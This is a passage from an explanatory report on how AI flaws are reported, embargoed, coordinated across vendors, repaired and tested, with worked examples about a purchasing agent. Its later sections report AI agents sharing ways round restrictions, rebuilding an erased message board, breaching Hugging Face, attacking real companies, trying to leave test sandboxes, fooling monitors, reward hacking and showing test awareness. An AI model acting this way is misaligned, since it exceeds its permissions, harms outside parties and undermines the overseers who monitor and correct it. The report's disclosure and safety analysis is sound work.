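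The purchasing agent would not qualify even if Anthropic extended the program to every kind of jailbreak, because nobody tried to defeat the agent's safeguards. Anthropic's policy in the 264-company study invited reports of any safety concern about Claude. That is closer to what the supplier needs, but the tuning firm would have to make a similar offer for its own model.

### A panel for disputed reports

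When a software vendor rejects a report, the finder's main option is to publish it and let others judge. This works poorly if only the vendor has the data needed to settle the dispute. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes sending such disputes to an independent panel.

Suppose a retailer's tests show more unwanted cancellations than the firm's model card allows. The retailer sends the firm the inputs and the resulting actions. The firm first checks whether the samples show what the report describes, then whether the behavior breaks a promise in the model card. The firm might object that half the tests used badly scanned invoices, which are rare in practice.

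The retailer could appeal. The panel would ask for the firm's own test results and could examine them without showing them to the retailer. If scanned invoices were common, or cancellations occurred without them, the panel could officially recognize the flaw. Otherwise it could reject the report and spare the firm an unfair public accusation.

The proposal has a loophole. A vendor may use its model card to exclude reports about known problems that it cannot or does not intend to fix within a year, so the firm could list unwanted cancellations there and reject every report about them. Retailers who read the card would at least be warned, but suppliers don't choose the agent, so they would gain nothing from the warning.

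Cattell and colleagues do address a related problem, in which a vendor disclaims a use that has become common. If the original model's developer said the model was not meant for making purchases but thousands of shops used it that way, the panel could recommend adding that use to the model card. But without legal backing, the panel's influence would depend largely on publicity.

The proposal included a trial at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 2024. Participants were to receive a model card, gather statistical evidence of flaws and submit reports to the vendor, and independent experts were to settle disputes. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) reports that hundreds of people took part. A conference is an easier setting than ordinary business because the vendor has agreed in advance to listen.

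### Sending one report to several companies

A panel can settle a dispute with one vendor, but other companies' models may have the same flaw. In 2025, 34 researchers called for a system that would let people who have no contract with a developer report flaws to everyone affected. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes the proposal. Developers would accept reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws, pay bounties for them and offer researchers a safe harbor. Researchers would file a standard report stating how often the problem occurs. A new coordination center would pass the report to developers, hosts and app makers, and decide when to tell the public.

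Some of the same researchers later built a reporting tool called FLARE-AI (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026). They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know where to report a flaw. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including AI developers and CERT/CC, and released a demonstration version on July 1, 2026.

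Suppose a researcher finds that a certain product description makes two companies' shopping agents buy the wrong item. FLARE-AI handles the report in these steps:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions, about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because possessing such material can itself be illegal, a yes to the last question leads to instructions for contacting the right authorities instead.
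2. The researcher names both models and describes the flaw. Only six fields are required, although a detailed report can have up to 30. The earlier answers determine which questions appear.
3. FLARE-AI produces one report in a standard format that other organizations' software can read. It uses the model names to suggest recipients, in this case both developers and perhaps CERT/CC and an incident database.
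4. The researcher changes the list if necessary and sends the report to everyone on it. Alternatively, the researcher can download the report and send it independently. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy.

At launch, only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly from the tool, so researchers still had to contact the rest themselves. Security researchers tested early versions on real flaws, and the team fixed problems they found. But the paper does not measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. Organizations that receive reports can still ignore them.

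FLARE-AI would help the supplier less than it would help the researcher. The supplier does not know which model the retailer uses, so the tool could not suggest the tuning firm as a recipient. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning. If the retailer provided the model's name and version, a single report could go to both the tuning firm and the original developer.

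### Publishing before a repair exists

A public report of a behavior that nobody can repair yet could teach others to reproduce it. A criminal could copy the invoice that makes the purchasing agent cancel orders. Agents might learn from reports too. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to exchange advice on getting around restrictions, and an agent searching the web could find similar advice in a detailed report of another agent's misbehavior.

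Project Zero has long argued that publishing a few unfixed software flaws does not help attackers much. Turning one of its reports into a working attack takes considerable skill, and people with that skill can usually find other flaws. This argument is less convincing for the purchasing agent, because copying an invoice takes no skill. It has also become less convincing for ordinary software, now that AI can do much of the work of building an attack.

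But keeping the problem secret leaves other deployers exposed. A retailer that has not heard about the cancellations has no reason to check its agent's orders, and another firm that has tuned the same model will not know to test for the problem. It may not stay secret anyway. Anthropic reports that, as AI improves, different people are increasingly finding the same software vulnerabilities, and something similar could happen with flaws in agents.

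The finder can avoid much of this conflict by publishing a warning before the details. Project Zero's 2025 trial did this by naming the vendor and product within about a week of a report. For the purchasing agent, the finder could warn retailers that version 2.1 sometimes cancels orders without being asked and advise them to require confirmation, without revealing what triggers the cancellations.

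If half the retailers followed this advice on day 7 instead of day 90, they would prevent about 4,150 unwanted cancellations. The warning would do more harm than good only if it led imitators to cause more than 50 extra cancellations a day, which would be difficult without the trigger. The finder should check the evidence first, since the tuning firm could lose customers over a false warning.

Early warnings are less useful when the public can't protect itself. If a jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, only the developer can block it, and even a general description might help someone rediscover it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe such jailbreaks in general terms once they are fixed or a set period has passed, while keeping the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.

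The purchasing agent's trigger does not need to stay secret for that long. The finder could give it immediately to the tuning firm, the tool provider and other firms that have tuned the same model. The trigger could become public once the tool provider requires confirmation for every cancellation, because a forged invoice could then cancel an order only if someone at the retailer approved it.

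## Coordinating many vendors on one flaw

A finder who gives the purchasing agent's trigger to a dozen companies needs them to keep it secret until all are ready, an agreement security teams call an embargo. Someone has to find every vendor whose product has the flaw, then choose an end date that suits companies working at different speeds. A vendor that releases its fix early can expose the other vendors' customers, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

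### Heartbleed, Meltdown and Spectre

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. It let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. A Google researcher found the flaw, and Google told the OpenSSL project on April 1, 2014. Within days, a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found it independently. The project had planned to publish a fix on April 9, but published it on April 7 because the second discovery made it more likely that attackers also knew about the flaw.

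A few companies, including the network provider Cloudflare, learned of the flaw early and protected their customers before it became public. Yahoo and Amazon Web Services learned of it with everyone else, and a day later researchers could still extract Yahoo users' passwords. The OpenSSL project could not have warned everybody, because anyone could download its software without registering.

Meltdown and Spectre, weaknesses in processors from Intel and other makers, let programs read data they should not have been able to see. Google reported them to the chip makers in June 2017, and the companies agreed to publish on January 9, 2018. But Linux developers prepared their fixes in public. Observers noticed the unusual hurry, an AMD engineer's message hinted at the cause, and press reports forced publication on January 3.

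Many smaller cloud companies learned of the weaknesses from the news. So did CERT/CC, which the embargo had left out even though its job was to advise everyone else. CERT/CC first advised replacing the processor, but soon changed this to installing updates.

*Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) collects many other early leaks. In 2023, the firmware company Phoenix Technologies mistakenly published an advisory eight days early. In May 2026, a researcher noticed a public change to Linux, worked out that it fixed a serious flaw (Dirty Frag), and published a working attack five days before the embargo was due to end. The researcher was not part of the embargo, so a stricter promise among its members would not have helped.

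### Guidelines and coordinators

FIRST, the association of response teams, publishes guidelines for flaws that affect several vendors. Security Magazine's *FIRST updates coordination principles for multi-party vulnerability coordination and disclosure* explains that earlier guidance focused on one finder and one vendor, and did not adequately cover open-source development, bug bounties and shared components.

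CERT/CC's *Measuring and Benchmarking MPCVD* (multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure) summarizes the guidelines, which describe common situations and recommend how to prevent or respond to each. In one, a finder tells a single vendor about a flaw in a component that other vendors also use. In others, a component's maker fails to warn the companies that build on it, or a vendor publishes before a fix is ready.

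A coordinator such as CERT/CC can take on much of this work. It looks for other products that contain the flawed component, contacts their makers, negotiates a disclosure date and publishes an advisory. Because it has no competing product, vendors may be more willing to share information with it than with one another.

The coordinator also has to decide whether to wait for vendors whose fixes are late. If four of five vendors have fixes, waiting protects the fifth vendor's customers but delays protection for everyone else. CERT/CC describes current practice as roughly following the majority, with some allowance for where the users and the greatest risks are. If the fifth vendor supplied most of the world's hospitals, for example, the coordinator might wait.

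### A model of six events

A case can end well because people handled it skillfully or because attackers happened not to notice the flaw. *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (Householder and Spring, 2022) presents a model for telling these apart. The model uses six events, which CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* defines in detail.

| Event | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V: vendor aware | The vendor knows of the flaw |
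| F: fix ready | The vendor has a fix that people could install |
| D: fix deployed | The fix is in place on the affected systems |
| P: public aware | The public knows of the flaw |
| X: exploit public | Anyone can find enough detail to reproduce an attack |
| A: attacks observed | There is evidence that someone has used the flaw in an attack |

Three rules limit the order of events:

- A vendor has to know of the flaw before it can have a fix ready, and the fix has to be ready before anyone can deploy it.
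- If the public learns of the flaw before the vendor does, the vendor learns of it immediately afterward.
- If someone publishes an exploit before the public knows of the flaw, the public learns of it immediately afterward.

Six events can occur in 720 orders. The first rule allows only one of the six ways to arrange V, F and D, which leaves 120 orders. The other two rules reduce these to 70 possible histories, all of which appear in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*.

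The model also describes where a case stands at any moment. The vendor may be unaware, aware, ready with a fix or finished deploying it. Each of the other three events has either happened or not, which makes eight combinations. The four vendor stages and eight combinations give 32 possible states.

CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* sets out 12 preferences about the order of events, which it uses to compare histories. Nine of them are that the vendor knowing about the flaw, a fix being ready and the fix being deployed should each come before public awareness, a public exploit and attacks. Two more are that public awareness should come before a public exploit and before attacks, since many owners have to install the fix themselves. The last is that a public exploit should come before attacks, because attackers have a bigger advantage when only they have the exploit. CERT/CC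 adds that this last preference is not a judgment on whether people should publish exploits.

The best history is V, F, D, P, X, A, which satisfies all 12 preferences. The worst is A, X, P, V, F, D, which satisfies none. One history is better than another if it satisfies every preference the other does and at least one more. Some pairs can't be ranked, such as when the fix comes out before the public learns of the flaw in one history and before attacks begin in the other.

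Householder and Spring then ask how often each preference would be met by chance. If every permitted next event were equally likely, vendors would learn of a flaw before attacks in 75 percent of cases, but CERT/CC calculates that a fix would be deployed before the public learned of the flaw in only 3.7 percent. The skill score is the improvement over chance divided by the greatest possible improvement. If vendors learned of flaws before attacks in 90 percent of observed cases, the score would be (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or 0.6.

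The score is a rough guide, since real events are not equally likely. The model also leaves out time, so a fix installed a minute before an attack counts as much as one installed a month before.

### How Vultron tracks a case

Householder also designed Vultron, a protocol that would let different organizations' case-tracking systems exchange messages about the same flaw. It tracks the report, the embargo and the six events.

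Each participant has its own record of the report. A vendor receives the report, decides whether it is valid, then either accepts it for work or defers it, and eventually closes it. A vendor can confirm a flaw and still defer the work, so receipt of a report does not mean that a fix is coming.

Each case has a single embargo status: none, proposed, active, under revision or ended. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes an embargo as an informal agreement, not a contract. A participant can leave at any time, though others may exclude it from later cases. An embargo should have a definite end and last a few days to a few months, because it becomes more likely to fail as more people join and more time passes.

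If a finder proposes a 30-day embargo and a vendor wants 90 days, Vultron recommends accepting the 30 days and continuing to negotiate, since both already agree on that much. Participants should not start an embargo once the public knows of the flaw or attackers are using it.

CERT/CC's *Model Interactions* tracks three of the six events separately for each vendor, namely whether the vendor knows about the flaw (V), whether a fix is ready (F) and whether the fix is deployed (D). The other three are the same for every vendor. They are whether the public knows about the flaw (P), whether an exploit is public (X) and whether attacks have been observed (A). Each vendor can be in four states and the shared events can be in eight, so a case with three vendors has 4 × 4 × 4 × 8, or 512, possible combined states.

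### Three vendors and one missing fix

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell purchasing agents tuned from the same open-weight model. A researcher finds that a certain invoice feature makes all three agents cancel orders, and nobody has exploited this flaw yet. Alder runs its agent as a hosted service, while Birch's and Cedar's customers run their own copies.

| Day | What happens | What changes in Vultron |
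|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher tells Alder and CERT/CC, and they agree to publish on day 45 | Alder aware; embargo active |
| 4 | CERT/CC finds Birch and Cedar, which accept the date and get the report | Birch and Cedar aware |
| 10 | All three confirm the flaw, but Cedar puts off the work | Alder and Birch accept the report; Cedar defers it |
| 22 | Alder corrects its hosted agent | Alder's fix ready and deployed |
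| 30 | Cedar asks for 90 days and the others refuse | Embargo under revision, then active with the old date |
| 40 | Birch finishes its fix and holds it for release | Birch's fix ready |
| 45 | CERT/CC publishes, and Birch releases its fix | Embargo ended; public aware |
| 50 | Someone posts a working forged invoice | Exploit public |
| 53 | Criminals start using it | Attacks observed |
| 70 | The last of Birch's customers install the fix | Birch's fix deployed |

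Alder's history is V, F, D, P, X, A, which satisfies all 12 preferences. As a hosted service, Alder could deploy the fix without first telling its customers. Birch's history is V, F, P, X, A, D, which satisfies nine, because its customers had to hear about the fix before they could install it. Cedar's history satisfies only six and never finishes. Its customers remain exposed, with a public exploit, known attacks and no fix.

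CERT/CC suggests judging such a case by the median result and by how much results vary between vendors. Two of the three vendors had fixes before publication, so the median looks good, but the variation shows that Cedar's customers did badly.

Publishing on day 45 was still reasonable. Birch's customers could not protect themselves until Birch released its fix, and Cedar had not started work on its own. On the same day, CERT/CC could advise Cedar's customers to require confirmation for every cancellation. The case for a short extension would be stronger if Cedar had ten times as many customers as the others combined, but only if Cedar committed engineers to the work.

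The example treats Birch's deployment as a single event on day 70, although CERT/CC points out that every installed copy has its own state. With 5,000 retailers, a coordinator would do better to track the percentage that have installed the fix.

### PHP2Shell

The programming language PHP powers about 70 percent of websites. In 2024 researchers found several worrying bugs in it, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the security company Calif used AI in 2026 to develop working attacks and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The attacks relied on two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, and let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

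The embargo did not hold to the end. Chainguard, which supplies secured software packages, released fixes to its customers before the agreed date.

PHP published its own fixes for versions 8.2 through 8.5 on October 21. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) notes that many servers also ran outdated versions.

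Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the fixes were released. Attack code appeared on the day of the release, and mass activity began shortly afterward. Syed and Khan (2026) note in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that Amazon was unsure whether the early attempts had worked on real systems. They also caution that the evidence does not show that the attackers used AI.

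Whittaker concluded on October 30 that the world had largely averted a wave of website hacks. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the exploit as ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with that assessment. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. It is hard to know whether rapid patching prevented a disaster or the attacks were less dangerous than people feared.

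Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploitation justified releasing the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports do not hold up. The dispute is partly about facts because, under CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, an embargo is effectively over once there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw. Even then, everyone in the embargo should publish whatever advice they have. A company that releases its fix early protects its own customers but also gives attackers a fix to study while everyone else waits.

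A WordPress flaw in July 2026 shows how short that wait has to be. Searchlight Cyber, the security company that found it, says an AI model located the flaw in about ten hours at a cost of about $25. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers began trying to use the flaw roughly 90 minutes after WordPress released the fix. If several vendors shared such a flaw, they would all need to release their fixes within about 90 minutes of the first.

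Project Zero and Anthropic attribute a rise in independent discoveries to AI, and that rise also threatens embargoes. Such discoveries are not new; Jericho cites a 2009 Windows flaw that at least six parties found independently. In 2026 the security company Aisle gave eight small, cheap AI models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased as a discovery by its Mythos model, and all eight detected it. Supplying the relevant code made the search much easier, but anyone can run such models over a whole program.

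These cases favor short embargoes with a plan for ending them early, but they don't justify abandoning embargoes. PHP's maintainers had fixes ready for four versions when they published, and defenders would have been worse off if Calif had simply posted its attacks.

PHP2Shell also shows the danger of dismissing a flaw because nobody can exploit it yet. The purchasing agent's cancellations may look random, but someone could use AI to test millions of invoices and find what triggers them.

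### Flaws shared through models, data and frameworks

Suppose again that 11 firms have tuned the model behind the purchasing agent and may all have inherited its flaw. If the flaw came from training data instead, unrelated models may also have it because their developers used the same faulty examples of order handling. If it came from a framework, it may affect agents that run on different models.

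CERT/CC says that even for ordinary software, nobody has solved the problem of identifying which vendors reuse a component. It considers software bills of materials, which list a product's components, a promising step. For an agent, such a list would have to include the original model, the training data and the tools, and it would still miss many users.

| Shared part | Where a coordinator could look | Who would be missing |
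|---|---|---|
| Original model | Model-sharing sites, where firms can state which model they started from | Firms that tuned it privately or did not name it |
| Training data | Developers' descriptions of their data | Developers that keep their data secret |
| Framework | Public code that uses it | Makers of private products |
| Tool server | The provider's customer accounts | Few direct users, since each needs an account |

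Longpre and colleagues found that organizations that receive reports of AI flaws do not share them by default, so a person who finds a flaw common to many models has to report it to each developer.

CERT/CC dealt with this problem in 2020, when it published a note about a weakness in models that classify things such as images. An attacker can make such a model misclassify an input by altering it slightly. The note covered classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's parameters, so no list of affected vendors could have been complete. CERT/CC knew of no complete fix, but it recommended training models to resist altered inputs and adding other layers of defense.

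Coordination was more conventional for LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors that could let one program read parts of another user's conversation with a chatbot. The security company Trail of Bits worked with CERT/CC to notify the affected chipmakers, including Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and published its findings in January 2024. Both cases involved AI, but only LeftoverLocals had a short list of companies that could each change their own product. A behavioral failure in an open-weight model is closer to the 2020 case.

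The history of a behavioral failure also starts differently. If "harm observed" replaces "attacks observed" in Householder and Spring's model, the purchasing agent's history begins with harm, because suppliers lose orders before any vendor knows why. A history that begins this way can satisfy at most seven of the 12 preferences. With the same substitution, Vultron's rules would forbid an embargo on the cancellations. An embargo could cover only the trigger and would have to end once someone exploited it.

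A coordinator can sometimes reduce the harm without a complete list of vendors. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a US government coordinator for reports of dangerous AI capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. The coordinator would pass these reports to "defenders", including government agencies and companies that can act on the risk, even if they did not build the model. Lost stock orders would not qualify as a dangerous capability, but a coordinator using the same approach would contact the tool provider, which can protect suppliers from all 11 versions without knowing who tuned them.

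The evidence may also change during an embargo. If a firm replaces version 2.1 of its model with version 2.2, an approved warning about the old version may no longer be accurate. Syed and Khan propose tying each approval to the exact evidence, recipients and text, so that a change to any of them requires a new approval. In a test, their software accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones. But they wrote the test scenarios themselves and have not tried the system on a real disclosure.

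### A secret held by thousands

Thirteen organizations could use the purchasing agent's trigger to prepare a remedy: the 11 tuning firms, the original model's developer and the tool provider. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it during the embargo, independently of the others, the trigger would have about a 99 percent chance of staying secret. If all 5,000 retailers also knew it, and each was as likely to leak it, that chance would fall below 1 percent.

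The real odds could be worse, because a couple of dozen people may see a report at a single vendor, by Jericho's estimate. Deployers such as retailers would be harder to vet than vendors, because anyone, including a criminal who wants the warning, can become a deployer by downloading the model. Once a secret goes to every deployer, the coordinator should assume that attackers have it.

The coordinator needs to share the trigger only with the 13, because retailers can act on a public warning that leaves it out. This gives some companies earlier notice than others, as happened with Heartbleed. The unequal notice is easier to justify here because the tool provider can use the information to protect every retailer and supplier on its server, including those that don't know about the flaw.

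The tool provider should add a confirmation step before any tuning firm releases a corrected model. If a corrected model came out first, an attacker could give the same invoices to the old and new versions, look for differences and discover the trigger. The confirmation step reveals much less because it applies to every cancellation. Once it is in place, the embargo might need to last only a few days, and a tuning firm that never produced a fix could not hold up the rest.

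## Repairing a behavior and checking the repair

Once the tool provider requires confirmation for cancellations, the tuning firms have time to correct their models. They must then show that the corrections work, which is much harder than testing a software patch.

### What a software patch provides

Suppose attackers can run code on a computer by getting someone to open a malformed image in a photo-editing app. An engineer finds the line of code that fails to check the image's size, adds the check and releases version 4.2. The same image now produces a harmless error message, and the engineer adds it to the tests that every later version must pass. A company with 800 copies of the app can scan its computers for the version number and list the ones that still need the update.

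The responders know the cause, have a changed version they can test in seconds, and can see who has installed it, but installation is the slow part. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations in 2025 and found that they had fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) concludes that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied more than a billion of the records behind these figures. The data predates the surge in AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so the delays could be longer now.

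The purchasing agent has no faulty line of code for its tuning firm to correct. Cattell and Ghosh observe that repairing a model may mean retraining it, changing its design or redefining its purpose. The failure is also so rare that a short test cannot show whether the repair worked.

### Repairs at each layer

Several parties could make a repair, and most of the options leave the model as it is.

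| Repair | What it changes | Who can apply it | How it reaches other owners | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's tendency to cancel orders | The tuning firm or the original developer | Each retailer installs a new version | Other behavior, including cancellations that staff want |
| Changed instructions | What the model reads before or during a task | Each retailer, or the framework maintainer through default settings | Retailers copy the text or update the framework | Other tasks, if the wording is too broad |
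| Filter | Which of the agent's proposed actions go ahead | The retailer, framework maintainer or tool provider | At once from the tool server, otherwise through an update | Legitimate actions that the filter blocks by mistake |
| Narrower permissions | What the agent's credentials allow | The retailer or tool provider | At once, if the tool provider changes them for everyone | Any task that needs the lost permission |
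| Human approval | Who makes the final decision | The retailer or tool provider | At once from the tool server | Speed, and staff may approve without reading |
| Removal of the tool | Whether the agent can cancel orders at all | The tool provider, or a retailer for its own copy | At once from the tool server | All automatic cancellations |

Retraining can have side effects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that learned during training to add excessive disclaimers, exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training tasks. A tuning firm that penalized unrequested cancellations could end up with a model that ignores requests to cancel.

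Changing an agent's instructions is quick and takes little effort. In one 2026 incident, a Claude model attacked a real company that it had mistaken for the fictional target of a security exercise. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model acted against the company in about 69 percent of runs. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23 percent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

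Instructions do not always work. *FIRE* (2026) tested reminders that appear when an agent is about to make a known mistake, such as changing a database without first copying it. The agent took the recommended step in 22 of 24 attempts, compared with 11 of 24 without a reminder and 13 of 24 with a sham reminder that appeared about as often. The reminders' content helped, but an instruction that fails in 2 of 24 attempts is not enough to prevent an action that must never happen.

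Checks for agent failures work best when a computer can verify the answer. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) developed checks from one set of failures and tested them on 120 new runs. The checks caught 93 percent of the failures and flagged none of the 64 correct runs. They found all 36 arithmetic errors but only 4 of the 8 cases in which the agent had made something up.

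Filtering actions by judging whether they are reckless is harder. Anthropic tested the filter from its coding product on three incidents. The filter would have blocked 66 percent of the model's actions in one incident but only 7 percent in another. A separate monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions in the first incident, because the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor flagged about 50 percent when Anthropic hid the reasoning from it.

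A fixed rule on tool calls avoids such judgments. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested an inexpensive model on airline tasks. The model succeeded in 29.6 percent of single attempts, but in all five attempts for only 8 percent of tasks. Runs that broke the airline's policy produced no error message, so an operator would not have known when to try again. A rule that blocks a known forbidden action works on every run it applies to.

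### Copies that a retrained model does not reach

If a developer hosts its model, a retrained version can reach every customer at once, along with any side effects of the retraining. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model stays the same until the person who has it replaces it. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, notes an apparent lack of processes for maintaining public models and deciding who is responsible for them.

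The tuning firm would also have to repeat its tuning on the corrected model, which might undo the correction. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered the training data as a safeguard. The filtering was effective but might not survive fine-tuning. Purchasing models are very different from these, but a tuning firm should check for the same problem.

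The retailers then have to install the new version. If half of them did so by day 43, the median in Verizon's study, the 2,500 copies not yet updated would still cancel about 50 orders a day. The updated copies would cancel about five a day if the repair made failures ten times rarer, and none if it were perfect.

The tool provider could encourage updates by asking each agent for its model version and keeping the confirmation step only for old versions. Retailers would then save staff time by updating. Some might report a false version to avoid the step, so the provider would still need to check a sample of cancellations from agents that report a new version.

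### How many test runs a repair needs

Suppose the tuning firm releases version 2.2, runs it on *n* test tasks and sees no unwanted cancellations. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. Any rate above 3/*n* would produce a clean test less than 5 percent of the time, so the firm can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

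Version 2.1 failed in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. To show that version 2.2 fails less often, the firm needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost $1,500 at five cents each. If it saw one failure, it would need about 47,000 runs in total.

If version 2.2 fails ten times less often, in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, the retailers' million daily tasks will still produce about 10 unwanted cancellations a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, which would cost about $15,000. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would average three failures in that test and have only a 5 percent chance of passing, so a model needs a much lower rate to be likely to pass.

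Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, warn that "zero is not a rate". They cite a study that found no cases of a certain kind of cheating in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930.

Their method, ALE, needs far fewer runs. It compares the probabilities the model gives each possible next word before and after fine-tuning, then reverses and exaggerates the change until failures become common. The researchers measure the failure rate at that point and extrapolate back to estimate the fine-tuned model's rate. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. With about 1,000 labeled runs, ALE could estimate rates near 1 in 100,000.

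The tuning firm has both versions of its model, so it could try ALE. But the paper's main examples are short pieces of code, while the purchasing agent works through many steps. A threefold error would also matter, since with an estimate of 10 unwanted cancellations a day, the true number could be anywhere from about 3 to 30.

### When a clean test misleads

The rule of three assumes that the test tasks resemble the retailers' real work and that the testers notice every failure. Suppose the agent cancels orders only when an invoice is badly scanned. Such invoices appear in 1 of every 5,000 tasks, and the agent cancels the order in half of those tasks, which gives the overall rate of 1 in 10,000. If the firm tested only clean invoices, even the unrepaired model would pass 30 million runs. The firm could also reach 30,000 runs by running the same 100 tasks 300 times each, but it would learn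 only how the model handles those 100 tasks.

If the firm knows that badly scanned invoices trigger the cancellations, it can test the repaired agent on 300 of them. If none causes a cancellation, the failure rate for such invoices has fallen from 50 percent to below 1 percent. The overall rate is then below 1 in 500,000, provided that bad scans were the only cause. Without knowing the trigger, the firm would need 1.5 million runs without a cancellation to show the same overall rate.

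The tuning firm should vary the badly scanned invoices, for example by changing their suppliers, currencies and layouts, because retraining might teach the model to handle only the examples it saw. *ProbeAgent* (2026) uses a similar idea to test explanations of failures. It builds new tasks that keep the conditions for a failure but change other details, for example by replacing a spreadsheet file with a database. It attributes the failure to the agent's behavior if there are at least three valid tests and at least two-thirds of them reproduce the failure.

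A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of its Mythos 5.2 model, signs of test awareness inside the model were linked to a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company reports little about whether this awareness makes behavior better or worse.

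More realistic tests would help check the repair. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. With retailers' permission, the tuning firm could replay their past tasks on a copy of the tool server that cannot send cancellations. A model would more easily recognize a test that used invented suppliers with names like "Test Company 4".

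### Repairs after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's first repair in July 2026 did not last. After the July 5 break-in to an internal system, staff blocked a known way of gaining extra access and rebuilt the system, which erased the agents' message board. By July 8, agents had found another way to build one. The repair had closed one route without changing the agents' behavior, and the Hugging Face intrusion followed.

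OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced broader changes: the company isolated risky work more strictly and began to require monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It also set clearer rules for who can stop a test and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

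OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the security test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

As evidence, OpenAI reports that models in the security test could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. It also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved those monitors using hindsight from the incident, so this result shows only that they can catch a repeat. Both results concern safeguards around the model, not the new training.

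Anthropic published more detailed comparisons after disclosing four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. It used simulations to test Mythos 5, the model in the incident that concerned it most, and two newer models.

| Behavior in simulation | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a security exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
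| Attempt to leave an isolated test environment | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The difference in the first row is too large to be chance over Anthropic's 150 runs. But the newer models are not repaired copies of Mythos 5, and the company could not find a single root cause. It suspects that better training tasks helped. In one replay of an earlier incident, however, Opus 5 backed down less often than the original model had.

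Anthropic also advises caution about the absolute rates, because its automated tester deliberately tried to provoke bad behavior. The newer models took severely harmful actions only in runs where their reasoning correctly described the situation as simulated. The tests may therefore overstate how often the models would cause real harm, though they could also understate it if a model behaves well because it recognizes a test.

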